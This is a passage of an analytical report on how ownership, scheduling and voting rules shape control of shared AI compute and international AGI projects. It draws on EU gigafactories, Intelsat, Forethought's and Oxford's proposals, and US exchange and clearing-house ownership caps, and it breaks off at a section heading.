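The strictest ownership rule applies to the gigafactory's coordinator, the organisation that signs for the consortium. It must have its headquarters in the EU, and people or organisations established there must control it, through shares or otherwise. Other partners may come from outside the EU, subject to security conditions. Companies from countries with a cooperation agreement are in principle exempt from the restrictions. One group preparing a bid, led by the Swedish telecoms company Telia, includes the British cloud firm Nscale, according to TelecomTV's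 *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

Before the competition opened, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium in which large non-European cloud providers held a dominant or controlling position. The final conditions are less strict. They allow these providers to join a consortium or rent time if they meet the requirements on EU control, security and jurisdiction, as Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* explains.

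All these rules concern where an owner is based. The amended regulation sets no maximum stake for any one partner, so a single European company could hold nearly all of the private capital. It also does not limit how much of the consortium's machine time one customer may rent. In the worked example, a frontier developer that met the conditions for foreign users could in theory rent all 105.1 million of the private hours without owning a share or joining the consortium.

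The possibility that the largest developers will buy machine time deserves more attention than a takeover by shareholding. The partners that TelecomTV names in the bids are mostly telecoms, cloud and construction companies, along with a bank and the Spanish government, but none of the leading US developers. These partners are unlikely to need most of the hours themselves, so they will have to find customers, who may well include the largest developers.

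Chip suppliers may also gain influence, because a consortium is allowed to include its own hardware supplier if the hosting agreement contains extra safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the US chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware. Even with a small stake, a supplier could steer the consortium towards its own products at the next upgrade, which rules about majority control would not prevent.

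### Facilities where funders do not divide the hours

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation in January 2024, allocates computing time by application. Researchers and teachers at US institutions describe a project and the resources it needs, and reviewers decide which proposals to support. A successful team gets a temporary allocation on a particular system, but not membership or a vote on how the programme is run. Companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, donate much of what NAIRR offers, although Garrido-Merchán groups it with EuroHPC as publicly funded computing for broad access.

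Because applicants cannot pay for a larger share, a rich member cannot buy most of the hours. However, a company that donates cloud credits still owns its machines and can choose which services to offer and whether to renew the gift. Researchers who build their software on its platform may also find it hard to leave. Reviewers tend to favour applicants with a record of large computing projects, who are often at universities that already have good machines.

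New York's Empire AI is closer to a conventional consortium. Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in January 2024 with more than $400 million in planned funding, including up to $275 million from the state. The founding members were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the state and city university systems, and the Simons Foundation, a private research funder. The machines are at the University at Buffalo. The state's money mainly buys time for researchers at the member institutions, whereas the gigafactory formula would entitle the state itself to roughly two-thirds of the hours. Researchers generally apply through their own institution, so a small department can get too little time even if its university gets a fair share.

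The most concrete terms come from a single university, Harvard, whose Kempner Institute has published the rules of its AI cluster for 2024–25. The institute's directors, its investigators and any associate faculty who have paid towards the cluster share 70 per cent of the capacity. Graduate students get 12 per cent, research fellows 11 per cent, associate faculty who have not contributed 6 per cent, and students in two undergraduate programmes 1 per cent. A contributing laboratory gets about three times as much capacity as a non-contributing one.

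Professors can buy a larger share if they contribute at least $300,000, which they may spread over three years. Someone who pays 5 per cent of the cost of a year's purchase is credited with 5 per cent of its computing power. For a purchase of 144 chips, that is 7.2 chips, or about 63,000 chip-hours a year. If eight chips fail after the warranty ends, the credit falls to 5 per cent of the remaining 136, or 6.8 chips.

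A professor who contributes to the Kempner Institute's shared computing facility never owns any hardware. The institute decides when to retire equipment, and it keeps everything without compensation if the professor leaves Harvard. Contributors get a larger share of machine time but no priority access, and the institute refuses outside money that comes with restrictions on who may use the machines or for what. Refusing such money would also be useful in a larger consortium, because it stops a donor from gaining control by attaching conditions to a gift. The $300,000 minimum contribution, however, favors well-funded laboratories, since only they can pay it.

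### How scheduling can favour large users

A percentage in a contract does not tell a user when a job will run. That depends on the scheduler, the software that decides which waiting job starts next. Many research clusters use *fair-share scheduling*, which gives priority to groups that have recently used less than their share. In one common formula, from the open-source scheduler Slurm, a group's priority factor is

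F = 2^(−U/S),

where U is the group's portion of recent use and S is its assigned share. A group with a 40 per cent share that has used 20 per cent scores 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. One with a 10 per cent share that has also used 20 per cent scores 2^(−2), or 0.25, so its next job normally waits longer. Old use gradually counts for less, so a group that has been busy regains priority over time.

Fair-share scheduling works well when every member has a steady supply of jobs. When some members are idle, the scheduler lets others use the spare capacity, which avoids waste but benefits groups that always have work waiting. If two members have equal shares and one needs only 20 per cent of the machine, the other can use the remaining 80 per cent without breaking a rule. When the first member submits more jobs, they go to the front of the queue, but most schedulers do not stop jobs that are already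 running. If the busier member has just started a week-long training run on most of the chips, the other may wait a week. The Kempner Institute warns its users that fair-share guarantees access only as an average over several months.

Letting the largest payer buy extra priority makes this worse. If its jobs always went first, a member with 30 per cent of the hours could use them when demand is highest, such as in the weeks before a conference deadline. The others would still get their full 70 per cent, but mostly at less useful times.

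Minimum job sizes can exclude small users. Training a large model takes hundreds of chips at once, so an operator may sensibly reserve part of the machine for large jobs to keep small ones from breaking it up. But if jobs there must use at least 512 chips, a laboratory that tests small models can never use that part, even if it has plenty of hours left. A safety team running thousands of short tests could have the same problem.

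Reserved blocks take capacity out of the queue for one project. On a 1,000-chip cluster, reserving 400 chips for 30 days uses 288,000 chip-hours and leaves everyone else with 60 per cent of the machine. The Kempner Institute allows such reservations for projects too large for other Harvard computers. A committee decides on requests, its decisions are final, and it need not give feedback. Large projects are the reason for having the cluster, so favouring them is reasonable, but this gives the committee considerable power over who does ambitious research. The institute reduces the harm to other users by allowing reservations to be paused or moved away from the two weeks before major conference deadlines.

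The EU has used the same tools to protect public users. The Council of the European Union required the joint undertaking to reserve gigafactory capacity for EU-funded research and to give that research scheduling priority. The board must also intervene if the division of the Union's time between types of user differs greatly from demand. These protections cover only the Union's share, which is 17 per cent of the hours in the worked example.

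Resale can undo an agreed division of machine hours without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose a developer is entitled to 30 per cent of a cluster's hours and a university to 40 per cent. If the university uses 25 per cent and sells the other 15 per cent to the developer, the developer now uses 45 per cent. Each sale may benefit both sides, and a ban on resale would leave chips idle. But if the university relies on the income, it will be reluctant to vote against the developer. A limit on each party's total use, including hours bought from other members and hours used by its affiliates, would address this more directly than a limit on its ownership stake.

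### What is known about actual use

Entitlements to machine time are much better documented than its actual use. Each host of a EuroHPC supercomputer must send the EuroHPC board an annual audit report with data on machine time. The board must monitor how the Union's share is used, by country and type of user, including commercial users. The 2021 regulation does not require the board to publish that breakdown, although outsiders can request it under EU rules on access to documents. EuroHPC announces which projects it has selected, but a project may use fewer hours than it was awarded.

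The Kempner Institute's percentages are also targets, and its guidelines give no figures for what each group has used. The US pilot's published list of supported projects shows who won access but not how many hours each type of user consumed. There appears to be no public breakdown of Empire AI's measured hours by type of user. The gigafactories have no usage to measure yet.

Publishing such figures would take little work, because every operator already keeps logs for scheduling or billing. A quarterly table could show each class of user's entitlement, hours used, typical waiting time and hours bought from others. Waiting time is the most important addition, since two groups with the same number of hours may have very different access. Without it, members cannot easily tell whether a small laboratory used little time because it needed little or because it gave up waiting.

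## How do voting rules turn stakes into control?

A contract can divide machine time, but members still have to decide on budgets, upgrades, admissions and changes to the contract. A member's share of the vote is a poor guide to its control over these decisions. In the gigafactory example with two paying states, one state had 17 per cent of the votes on the EuroHPC board but could never change the outcome. How much control a stake brings depends on how the founders convert it into votes and on how many votes a decision needs.

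### Ways of distributing votes

The simplest rule is one member, one vote. It protects small members, but those who pay for most of a facility may refuse to let everyone else decide how to spend the money. It also lets members gain influence by recruiting allies. If one developer in a nine-member consortium persuaded eight of its customers to join, it would lead a bloc of nine votes out of 17.

When voting is by stake, each member has votes in proportion to its capital, as in an ordinary company. This encourages large investments, but a member with more than half of the capital wins every vote that needs a simple majority.

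When votes are allocated by use, each member's share depends on how much of the service it consumes, so an early investor cannot keep control of a facility it has stopped using. In a compute consortium, however, the heaviest user would probably be a frontier developer, so this rule could give most votes to the member that the others fear. The rule suits a testing body even less, because a developer could gain votes by submitting more models.

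Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two separate counts, such as two-thirds of the capital and half of the members. Large payers therefore need support from small members, who in turn cannot spend the large payers' money without their consent. Deadlock is more common because either group can block a proposal.

A veto is one member's power to block a decision. A charter may grant one explicitly, but many vetoes result from the voting threshold. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, any member with more than a third has a veto. A cap on each member's votes can remove it, and some exchanges and clearing houses have used caps for this reason. Founders who adopt a cap also have to choose whether to discard the excess votes or give them to other members.

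### Measuring the power of a vote

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote matters. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise weighted voting in local government. A member is decisive when a group of other members would lose without its vote and win with it. The index is the member's share of all such cases:

β(i) = s(i) ÷ [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)],

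where s(i) is the number of losing groups that member i would turn into winning ones.

Suppose five members, A to E, hold stakes of 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5 per cent and have one vote for each percentage point. A decision needs 51 votes. The other four members can form 16 different groups, counting the empty one, and A is decisive for 13 of them. The exceptions are the empty group, which leaves A with only 45 votes, E alone, which brings A to 50, and B, C, D and E together, who have 55 votes without A. By the same count, B, C and D are each decisive for three groups and E for one. The total is 23, so A's index is 13 ÷ 23, or 57 per cent.

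Now cap each member at 25 votes and discard the excess. Only A loses any, so 80 votes remain and a majority is 41.

| Member | Stake | Power without the cap | Votes under the cap | Power with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 13 of 23 (57%) | 25 | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| B | 25 | 3 of 23 (13%) | 25 | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| C | 15 | 3 of 23 (13%) | 15 | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| D | 10 | 3 of 23 (13%) | 10 | 2 of 26 (8%) |
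| E | 5 | 1 of 23 (4%) | 5 | 2 of 26 (8%) |

Without the cap, B has two and a half times D's stake but no more power, because A needs only one partner and either B or D is enough. With the cap, A and D together have only 35 votes, so D becomes a much less useful partner and loses power. B gains the most, so a cap adopted to protect small laboratories from the largest developer may mainly help the second-largest.

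The cap has a different effect when decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Without the cap, a proposal needs 67 votes, and B, C, D and E have only 55 between them, so A has a veto. E's vote never affects the result. With the cap, a proposal needs 54 of the 80 remaining votes, so the other four can use their 55 votes to pass it over A's objection, but only if they all agree. A can therefore still block a proposal with the support of any one of them, including E.

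These results depend on details that founders can easily overlook. If the charter defines two-thirds as a share of the original 100 votes, a proposal still needs 67 votes and A keeps its veto despite the cap. Without an affiliates clause, A could move 20 points of its stake to a subsidiary and again control 45 of 100 votes.

The index also treats every combination of members as equally likely, which is rarely true. If A and B are both frontier developers and usually agree, their 50 of the 80 capped votes will carry any simple-majority vote on which they do. A combined limit on all developers would prevent this, but a separate limit on each would not. The index doesn't measure who drafts the proposals or who could damage the consortium by leaving. It is most useful for comparing draft rules before anyone knows how members will align.

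### Intelsat's interim rules

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, combined several of these rules. The US and its allies created it in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, studies it as a precedent for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. According to the paper, the US could have built a satellite system alone but chose a joint one, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries.

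Each government either signed the operating terms itself or chose a telecommunications body to sign them. The US chose Comsat, a private company established under a 1962 law. Each signatory's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0 per cent for Comsat, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and smaller quotas for 15 other countries. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought explains that long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii also counted, which raised the American figure.

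Comsat, the US member, could win any ordinary vote alone once enough members were present, so its Banzhaf index for those decisions was 100 per cent. But the agreement listed 14 matters, including budgets, user charges, large contracts and the type of satellite, that required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. The other members together had 39, so Comsat could block any of these decisions but needed allies to make one.

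For some of the decisions needed to get the first satellites working, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. With their support, the US could overrule a united Europe, which could only delay these decisions. Once new members had diluted the founders' quotas, the three countries no longer had enough votes.

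The founders also limited that dilution. Countries not on the original list could together receive at most 17 per cent, so the founders kept at least 83 per cent of their original quotas. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61.0 × 0.83). (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 per cent, apparently by swapping two digits. That figure would have let the US fall just below half.) The US would have lost its veto over the 14 matters only if its share had dropped to 43.75 per cent, leaving the others with 56.25 votes, 12.5 more than the US.

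Comsat also had influence as Intelsat's manager, because it prepared the annual budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose most contractors. The other members could vote against its plans, but they usually had to start from them. They did control its fee, which was one of the 14 protected matters.

### The permanent rules

The US had accepted from the beginning that the members would negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms, agreed in 1971 and in effect from 1973, gave the US much less control.

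| | Interim terms (1964) | Permanent terms (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the votes | A quota based on expected use | Measured use, updated every year |
| Largest vote | 61.0% at the start | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | The largest member's number of votes plus 12.5 | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
| Bodies with equal votes | None | Two |
| Owner of the satellites | The signatories, in proportion to what they paid | Intelsat |
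| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition |

Under the 1971 agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), each signatory's investment share matched its share of all use. The operating rules published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau measured use by the charges a signatory owed over the previous six months and normally reset the shares on 1 March. Signatories had to contribute capital in the same proportions, according to the text published by the Government of Malta. If a signatory's use rose from 3 to 5 per cent of the total, it had to provide 5 per cent of the capital, and its votes could rise too.

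Governors' votes, however, came only from use for international public services and for domestic links across seas, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers. A country that used the satellites for ordinary domestic television had to invest more but gained no votes for it. A compute consortium could similarly base votes only on hours spent on public research or safety testing, so that commercial training would bring machine time without votes. Someone would have to check what each job was for, which is harder than checking where a telephone call goes.

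*Article IX*, reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, capped each member of the Board of Governors at 40 per cent of the votes and split any excess equally among the other governors. Suppose the largest member's use entitled it to 52 per cent on a board of 21. The extra 12 points would give each of the other 20 governors 0.6 points. A governor with 1 per cent would rise to 1.6, while one with 12 per cent would rise only to 12.6. Equal sharing therefore helps small members much more than discarding the excess would.

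A member capped at 40 per cent of the votes can still veto decisions that need two-thirds, because the others have only 60 per cent. Intelsat's founders solved this by also letting a decision pass if all governors but three agreed, however few votes they held. On a board of 20, 17 governors could overrule the largest member, so it needed three allies to block a decision. Decisions passed by two-thirds of the votes also needed the support of at least four governors, which stopped two or three large users from deciding everything.

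Five or more small countries from one region could also jointly appoint a governor, regardless of how much they had invested, though the board could have at most five such governors. These governors had few weighted votes, but each counted fully when the board used the second route.

Governments had one vote each in an Assembly of Parties, and signatories had one vote each in a separate meeting. The signatories' meeting could set general rules on prices and dividing capacity, but only on the board's recommendation. The Assembly decided on treaty amendments but mostly gave views on other policy. The agreement barred both bodies from interfering in the board's work, so most decisions about money stayed with the board's weighted votes. Access did not depend on votes, because every applicant paid the same price for the same type of use.

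According to Forethought, Intelsat's members took most decisions under the interim terms unanimously. They may well have compromised because they knew who would win a vote, but the lack of contested votes makes it hard to tell how much the voting rules changed what Intelsat did.

### Why the members sold Intelsat

Intelsat's end had more to do with competition than with its voting rules. Testifying to the US Congress for its audit office, Hecker (2005), in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, said that cheaper technology allowed private companies to enter the market in the 1980s. President Reagan decided in 1984 that competing systems were in the national interest, and PanAmSat began launching satellites in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables also took business from Intelsat.

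The new companies complained that Intelsat had legal immunity and often paid no tax. Many of its signatories were state telephone companies that decided which satellite operators could enter their national markets, and they had a financial interest in keeping Intelsat's competitors out. Members of an AI testing body could face a similar conflict of interest if governments made its approval a condition of selling a model.

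Another reason some signatories wanted change was that they thought decisions among so many governments took too long for Intelsat to keep up with private competitors. In July 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and the signatories received shares in proportion to their investment. Four private investors bought the company in January 2005. According to an Intelsat official whom Hecker cites, no former signatory kept a stake.

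The governments left a small treaty body, ITSO, to monitor the company's public service duties. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) recounts that the treaty's members voted in 2007 to amend it to protect orbital positions and radio frequencies they regarded as a common heritage. The 40 per cent cap could not help by then because it had applied to votes on a board that no longer ran the satellites. An AI consortium that wants its limits to last therefore needs rules on who may buy its assets and what duties the buyer must accept.

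### Forethought's AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat model into a specific plan, though Forethought calls the note a work in progress and says many details are probably wrong. It proposes nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later.

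The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Other countries and large companies could buy a further 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", including non-members that agree not to train frontier models without permission. Companies could share in the profits but not vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make all of them alone, and every other member's Banzhaf index would be zero. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding what values and limits to give it, releasing a model and changing the treaty. Any decision not listed as major would be ordinary, which gives the US most of the residual control.

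The plan does not make clear whether its safeguard on major decisions, a two-thirds majority, is measured against all equity or only voting equity. If all equity counts, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, just above the threshold, so almost any founder could block a major decision until other countries invest. If only voting equity counts, the US starts with 52 of 67 points, or 78 per cent, and can meet the requirement alone. It would keep that power until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale, and purchases by companies would not reduce it. This calculation assumes that non-members' equity carries no votes, which seems to be the intention. Forethought's statement that the US would have 52 per cent of the votes suggests that all equity counts, but this would have to be written into a treaty.

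The founders' test would matter a great deal in either case, because six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision. Any four could block one, including the four chip-producing countries acting together. But the draft treaty in the same note mentions only the two-thirds vote. Without the founders' test, and with only voting equity counted, the US would effectively control the early project.

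In addition to voting rules, Forethought proposes putting half of the data centres outside the US and giving every founder's leadership access to shutdown switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its finished models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures address a weakness of voting rules, which is that a government that physically controls the machines can ignore a vote it has lost. But a switch that one founder can use alone also gives that founder a much stronger veto than the treaty provides.

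Member countries could buy advanced chips and would share in the profits. Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted use of the models, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the project could change.

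Under the plan, frontier developers would have no votes, but one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would build the AI under contract. Like Comsat, the contractor would know more than the governors about what was possible, what it cost and how long it would take. It could also become very hard to replace mid-project. For a plan meant to keep powerful AI under shared control, this dependence on the contractor is a bigger problem than the exact voting percentages, because voting rules don't help the governors judge whether the contractor's advice is honest.

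### The Oxford blueprint and CERN

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership without the US or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The paper estimates that the US controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. It projects that a leading AI cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, though it also cites much higher forecasts.

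The blueprint sets no voting weights. It calls for member states to oversee an appointed leadership with enough freedom to act quickly, and it leaves the rest to the founders. Leaving the weights open is understandable in a proposal meant to attract governments, but it postpones the hardest negotiation. France, Germany, Japan and Britain, for example, could agree that they need a joint model and still disagree for years about who decides when to release it.

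The paper is more specific about what members would get. Their access and licensing rights could grow with their contributions of money, computers, data or staff. Domestic companies would have guaranteed, cheap access to the models and could build their own products on them. Countries that wanted a smaller role could join as research partners. The partnership would try to avoid machines owned by foreign companies or located in non-member states, because those companies or governments could cut off access.

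Giving members access in proportion to their contributions makes more sense for machine time than for finished models, which every member can use at once. Abecassis and colleagues point out that training is a large fixed cost, while the cost of running a model grows with the number of users. The partnership could therefore license each model to all members and divide only the machine time according to what each member pays. Small contributors would have more reason to join, although large ones might ask why they should pay more for the same licence.

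The blueprint's contribution rules draw on those of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states pay roughly in line with their national income, but each generally has one vote on its council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as a country that pays less than one per cent. This works partly because no member pays for most of the laboratory. A country that paid 52 per cent would be much less likely to accept one vote out of nine.

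CERN also produces mainly published science, which members can use even if they lost the last vote. A frontier model has immediate commercial and military value, so a decision to delay or restrict it could harm a member far more than a decision about a particle detector. CERN is therefore a better precedent for a shared research cluster or a programme to develop new tests than for a project that builds frontier models. Intelsat is closer to such a project because it sold a commercial service, but its members did not expect satellites to replace most human work.

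### Would the largest contributor accept a limit?

The member with the most money and technology can refuse to join a consortium that imposes a cap, but sometimes it accepts limits. In Intelsat, the US had a large technical lead in 1964 and still accepted a rule that required allied votes. In 1971 it agreed to a 40 per cent cap.

The US had good reasons to give up later influence over the satellite network, but they may not apply to AI. A global network needed ground stations and radio frequencies in other countries, so the US could not complete it without their consent. American officials also expected their lead to shrink. They thought the most important choice, the type of satellite, would come early, and they were willing to give up later influence to control it. In AI, the most important decisions may come last, when a project is about to build or release its most powerful system. Forethought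 acknowledges that a country that expects its lead to grow has little reason to promise better terms later.

Forethought's proposal largely avoids the objection by giving the US a majority from the start. Forethought argues that the US would still gain from sharing costs, attracting foreign researchers and securing its chip supply. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than any European country had over satellites. But such threats could fail, and Forethought admits that many look unlikely today, though it thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close.

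The blueprint avoids the objection by leaving out the country most likely to refuse. The same problem then arises, on a smaller scale, with the largest remaining contributor. A cap should be easier to accept if several members pay similar amounts and each needs the others to reach the necessary size. If the shares are 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15 per cent, a 25 per cent cap takes no votes from anyone at the start. It only prevents a member from buying control later, when the others may have become too dependent to leave.

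This suggests that founders should agree on a cap before anyone exceeds it. Intelsat's members instead reduced American power after seven years, but they had committed in writing to negotiate permanent terms. Forethought borrows that commitment and would require new terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI makes its owner much more powerful, the US might no longer need its partners' chips or consent after five years, so a limit that applied from the first day would protect the partners better than a promise to negotiate.

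### Would excluded states accept the result?

Intelsat's founders also left most of the world out of the first negotiations. American officials expected developing countries to demand equal votes and feared the Soviet Union would cause delays at the United Nations. They made this exclusion easier to accept by opening membership to every country in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Hecker counts 85 member nations at the time of the permanent agreement. The Soviet Union started a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

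China is in a much stronger position in AI than the Soviet Union was in commercial satellites. It has its own frontier developers and, by Abecassis and colleagues' estimate, three times as much AI compute as the EU. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would invite China to buy equity and join, but the US could win every ordinary vote. If China refused and kept training large models, the members would cut it off from AI-related trade. China might well see this as a reason to speed up its own programme, which would undermine the project's aim of slowing development at dangerous moments.

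Smaller countries would have fewer alternatives. They would receive some income from the equity reserved for countries in good standing, half of which would be divided equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, the equal half would give each about 0.03 per cent of the total equity, which might be a lot of money if AGI were as profitable as Forethought expects. But members would decide which countries remained in good standing, so a government could lose its income and its access to AI through a vote it had no part in. Allowing an independent appeal against such decisions would be a small concession for the founders and would make the offer considerably more credible.

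The blueprint's partnership would exclude the two countries with the most AI compute, which do not need its models. But Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can continue to buy American AI chips, so the US could still stop the partnership by restricting chip exports. Such a restriction would affect the partnership as much as a veto on its board would, and the members could not overturn it under any voting rule.

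## Do ownership caps stop dominant members from taking control?

An ownership cap takes effect earlier than a voting rule because it limits the stake a member can acquire. US financial markets have used such caps for more than twenty years. A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers and also polices the brokers who trade on it. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and covers the loss if one of them defaults. Like an AI testing body, both need money and expertise from the firms they must oversee, so regulators have argued at length about how large a stake those firms should hold.

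### The limits in a stock exchange's charter

The Texas Stock Exchange, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in September 2025, is a recent example. A parent company, TXSE Group, owns the whole exchange, so the caps apply to the parent's shareholders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Texas Stock Exchange LLC* (2025), no shareholder may own more than 40 per cent of the parent's stock. A broker or dealer that trades on the exchange may not own more than 20 per cent of the stock or cast more than 20 per cent of the votes.

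Brokers face the lower limit because the exchange has to investigate and discipline them. A broker that controlled the exchange could tell the exchange's staff to ignore a breach of the rules, or the staff might hesitate to act even without being told. An outside investor has less to gain from weak enforcement. An AI testing body could likewise set a stricter limit for developers whose models it tests than for foundations, insurers or universities.

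To prevent evasion, the company counts a shareholder's stock together with that of its "Related Persons", who include anyone with whom it has an agreement, written or not, to acquire, hold, vote or sell shares together. A shareholder with 5 per cent or more of the voting stock must report all its holdings if the company asks. If someone tries to buy more than the limit, the company registers the purchase only up to the limit and treats the remaining shares as still belonging to the seller. If someone is already above the limit, the company must buy back the excess at par value, as far as it legally has the funds. Par value is usually far below the market price, so breaking the rule could be very expensive. The board can waive the 40 per cent limit if the SEC approves, but it cannot waive either limit on brokers.

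The exchange also has protections that do not depend on share ownership. At least half of its directors must come from outside the industry, and at least a fifth must represent brokers that own no stock in it. A compute consortium could reserve board seats in the same way to give small users a say without asking them for capital.

### The 2010 proposals

After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators proposed stricter caps for clearing houses that handle swaps. In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. Large banks had mostly arranged swaps privately, and many people believed this earned them more than an open market would. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required suitable swaps to go through a clearing house and, where possible, to trade on a regulated venue. Banks that controlled a clearing house could therefore protect their private business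 by declaring a swap unsuitable. They could also keep out rivals by setting entry conditions that smaller firms could not meet.

In mid-2009, five banks held about $197 trillion of the $203.5 trillion in derivatives at US commercial banks. Representative Stephen Lynch told Congress that five banks also owned 95 per cent of the country's clearing houses. He proposed limiting the largest dealers to a combined 20 per cent of a clearing house. Congress required rules on conflicts of interest but let the regulators decide whether to include numerical limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *Conflicts of Interest in Derivatives Clearing* explains.

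The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, chose to include limits on voting shares in its *Requirements for Derivatives Clearing Organizations, Designated Contract Markets, and Swap Execution Facilities* (2010). Clearing houses could choose between two sets of limits, and the limit for trading venues was looser.

| | Limit for one holder | Limit for large banks and dealers together |
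|---|---|---|
| Clearing house, option A | 20% for any member | 40% |
| Clearing house, option B | 5% for any member, large bank or dealer | None |
| Trading venue | 20% for any member | None |

The same percentage limits applied to votes and to the shareholders of any parent company. The class of large banks and dealers included bank groups with more than $50 billion in assets, swap dealers, and their affiliates. A clearing house could apply for a temporary waiver, but its owners would have to sell down to the limit when the waiver ended. The SEC (2010) proposed similar limits for the smaller group of swaps it regulates, mostly those linked to individual securities.

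The CFTC chose 20 per cent because economic research suggested that a stake of this size can control a company whose other shares are widely spread. It set the class limit at 40 per cent so that large dealers, who had the capital and skill to manage a clearing house's risks, could influence a clearing house without controlling it. The 5 per cent option resembled the practice of LCH.Clearnet, a large clearing group. Its chief executive, Roger Liddell, told the regulators that the group had capped votes at 5 per cent for many years to make it unlikely that there would ever be fewer than 20 shareholders.

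### What dealers, smaller firms and the Justice Department argued

At a public meeting in August 2010, James Hill of Morgan Stanley argued that clearing did not make swaps less profitable, so dealers had no reason to obstruct it. He also pointed out that members pay into a fund that covers losses when another member defaults. If a clearing house accepts a contract nobody can value, or a member that cannot absorb losses, the other members may have to pay. Hill therefore thought those with money at risk should help decide what to clear and whom to admit.

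This is a good argument for clearing houses, but it applies only partly to AI. Members of a compute consortium share losses if the operator buys the wrong chips. Developers in a testing body have no comparable fund at risk when the body approves a rival's dangerous model, although a serious accident could damage the whole industry.

Dealers and trading platforms also warned that ownership caps could deprive new venues of capital. Lee Olesky, head of the trading platform Tradeweb, recalled that four banks had backed it when it started in 1997. The owners sold the whole company in 2004, and for the next four years no bank owned any of it. His example suggests that a new institution may need its largest users' money at first but not permanently. The CFTC partly accepted the concern about capital and proposed no class limit for trading venues, because large dealers were the most likely source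 of money for new ones.

Smaller firms said that incumbents were already keeping them out. Jason Kastner of the Swaps and Derivatives Market Association described a brokerage that cleared 13 per cent of the business at a large Chicago exchange but could not become a member for swaps. He blamed this on conflicts of interest within the exchange's risk committee and said that incumbents could nearly always find a "financial stability" reason to delay an application. The CFTC reported his account without ruling on it. An AI consortium could face similar disputes, because a developer can easily present excluding a rival as a security precaution.

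The US Department of Justice supported the limits on single holders but thought trading venues needed a class limit too. In a December 2010 letter, it calculated that under the 20 per cent cap three dealers could control a venue and five could own all of it. The large dealers had much the same interest in limiting access, so preventing any one of them from dominating would not be enough. The department compared the result to the largest airlines owning the landing rights at every US airport. It also asked for a majority of independent directors on venues' boards, rather than the 35 per cent the CFTC had proposed.

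The Justice Department thought a class cap might even increase investment. If dealers together could own only 40 per cent of each venue, some would have a reason to sponsor new ones, and competition would lower fees. This is plausible for trading, but AI testers might compete by being lenient, so more testers would not necessarily help the public.

LCH.Clearnet opposed any class limit and said Congress had been right to reject one. Six industry associations also sent the CFTC a response to the Justice Department, according to JD Supra's *Industry Groups Respond to DOJ*. The European Commission had rejected ownership limits in its own proposal for clearing houses because it expected governance rules to work better and feared side effects on market structure. It would instead have let regulators refuse or withdraw authorisation if a large shareholder was unsuitable. This approach is more flexible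 than a fixed percentage, but it depends on a regulator willing to confront a powerful owner.

### What the regulators adopted

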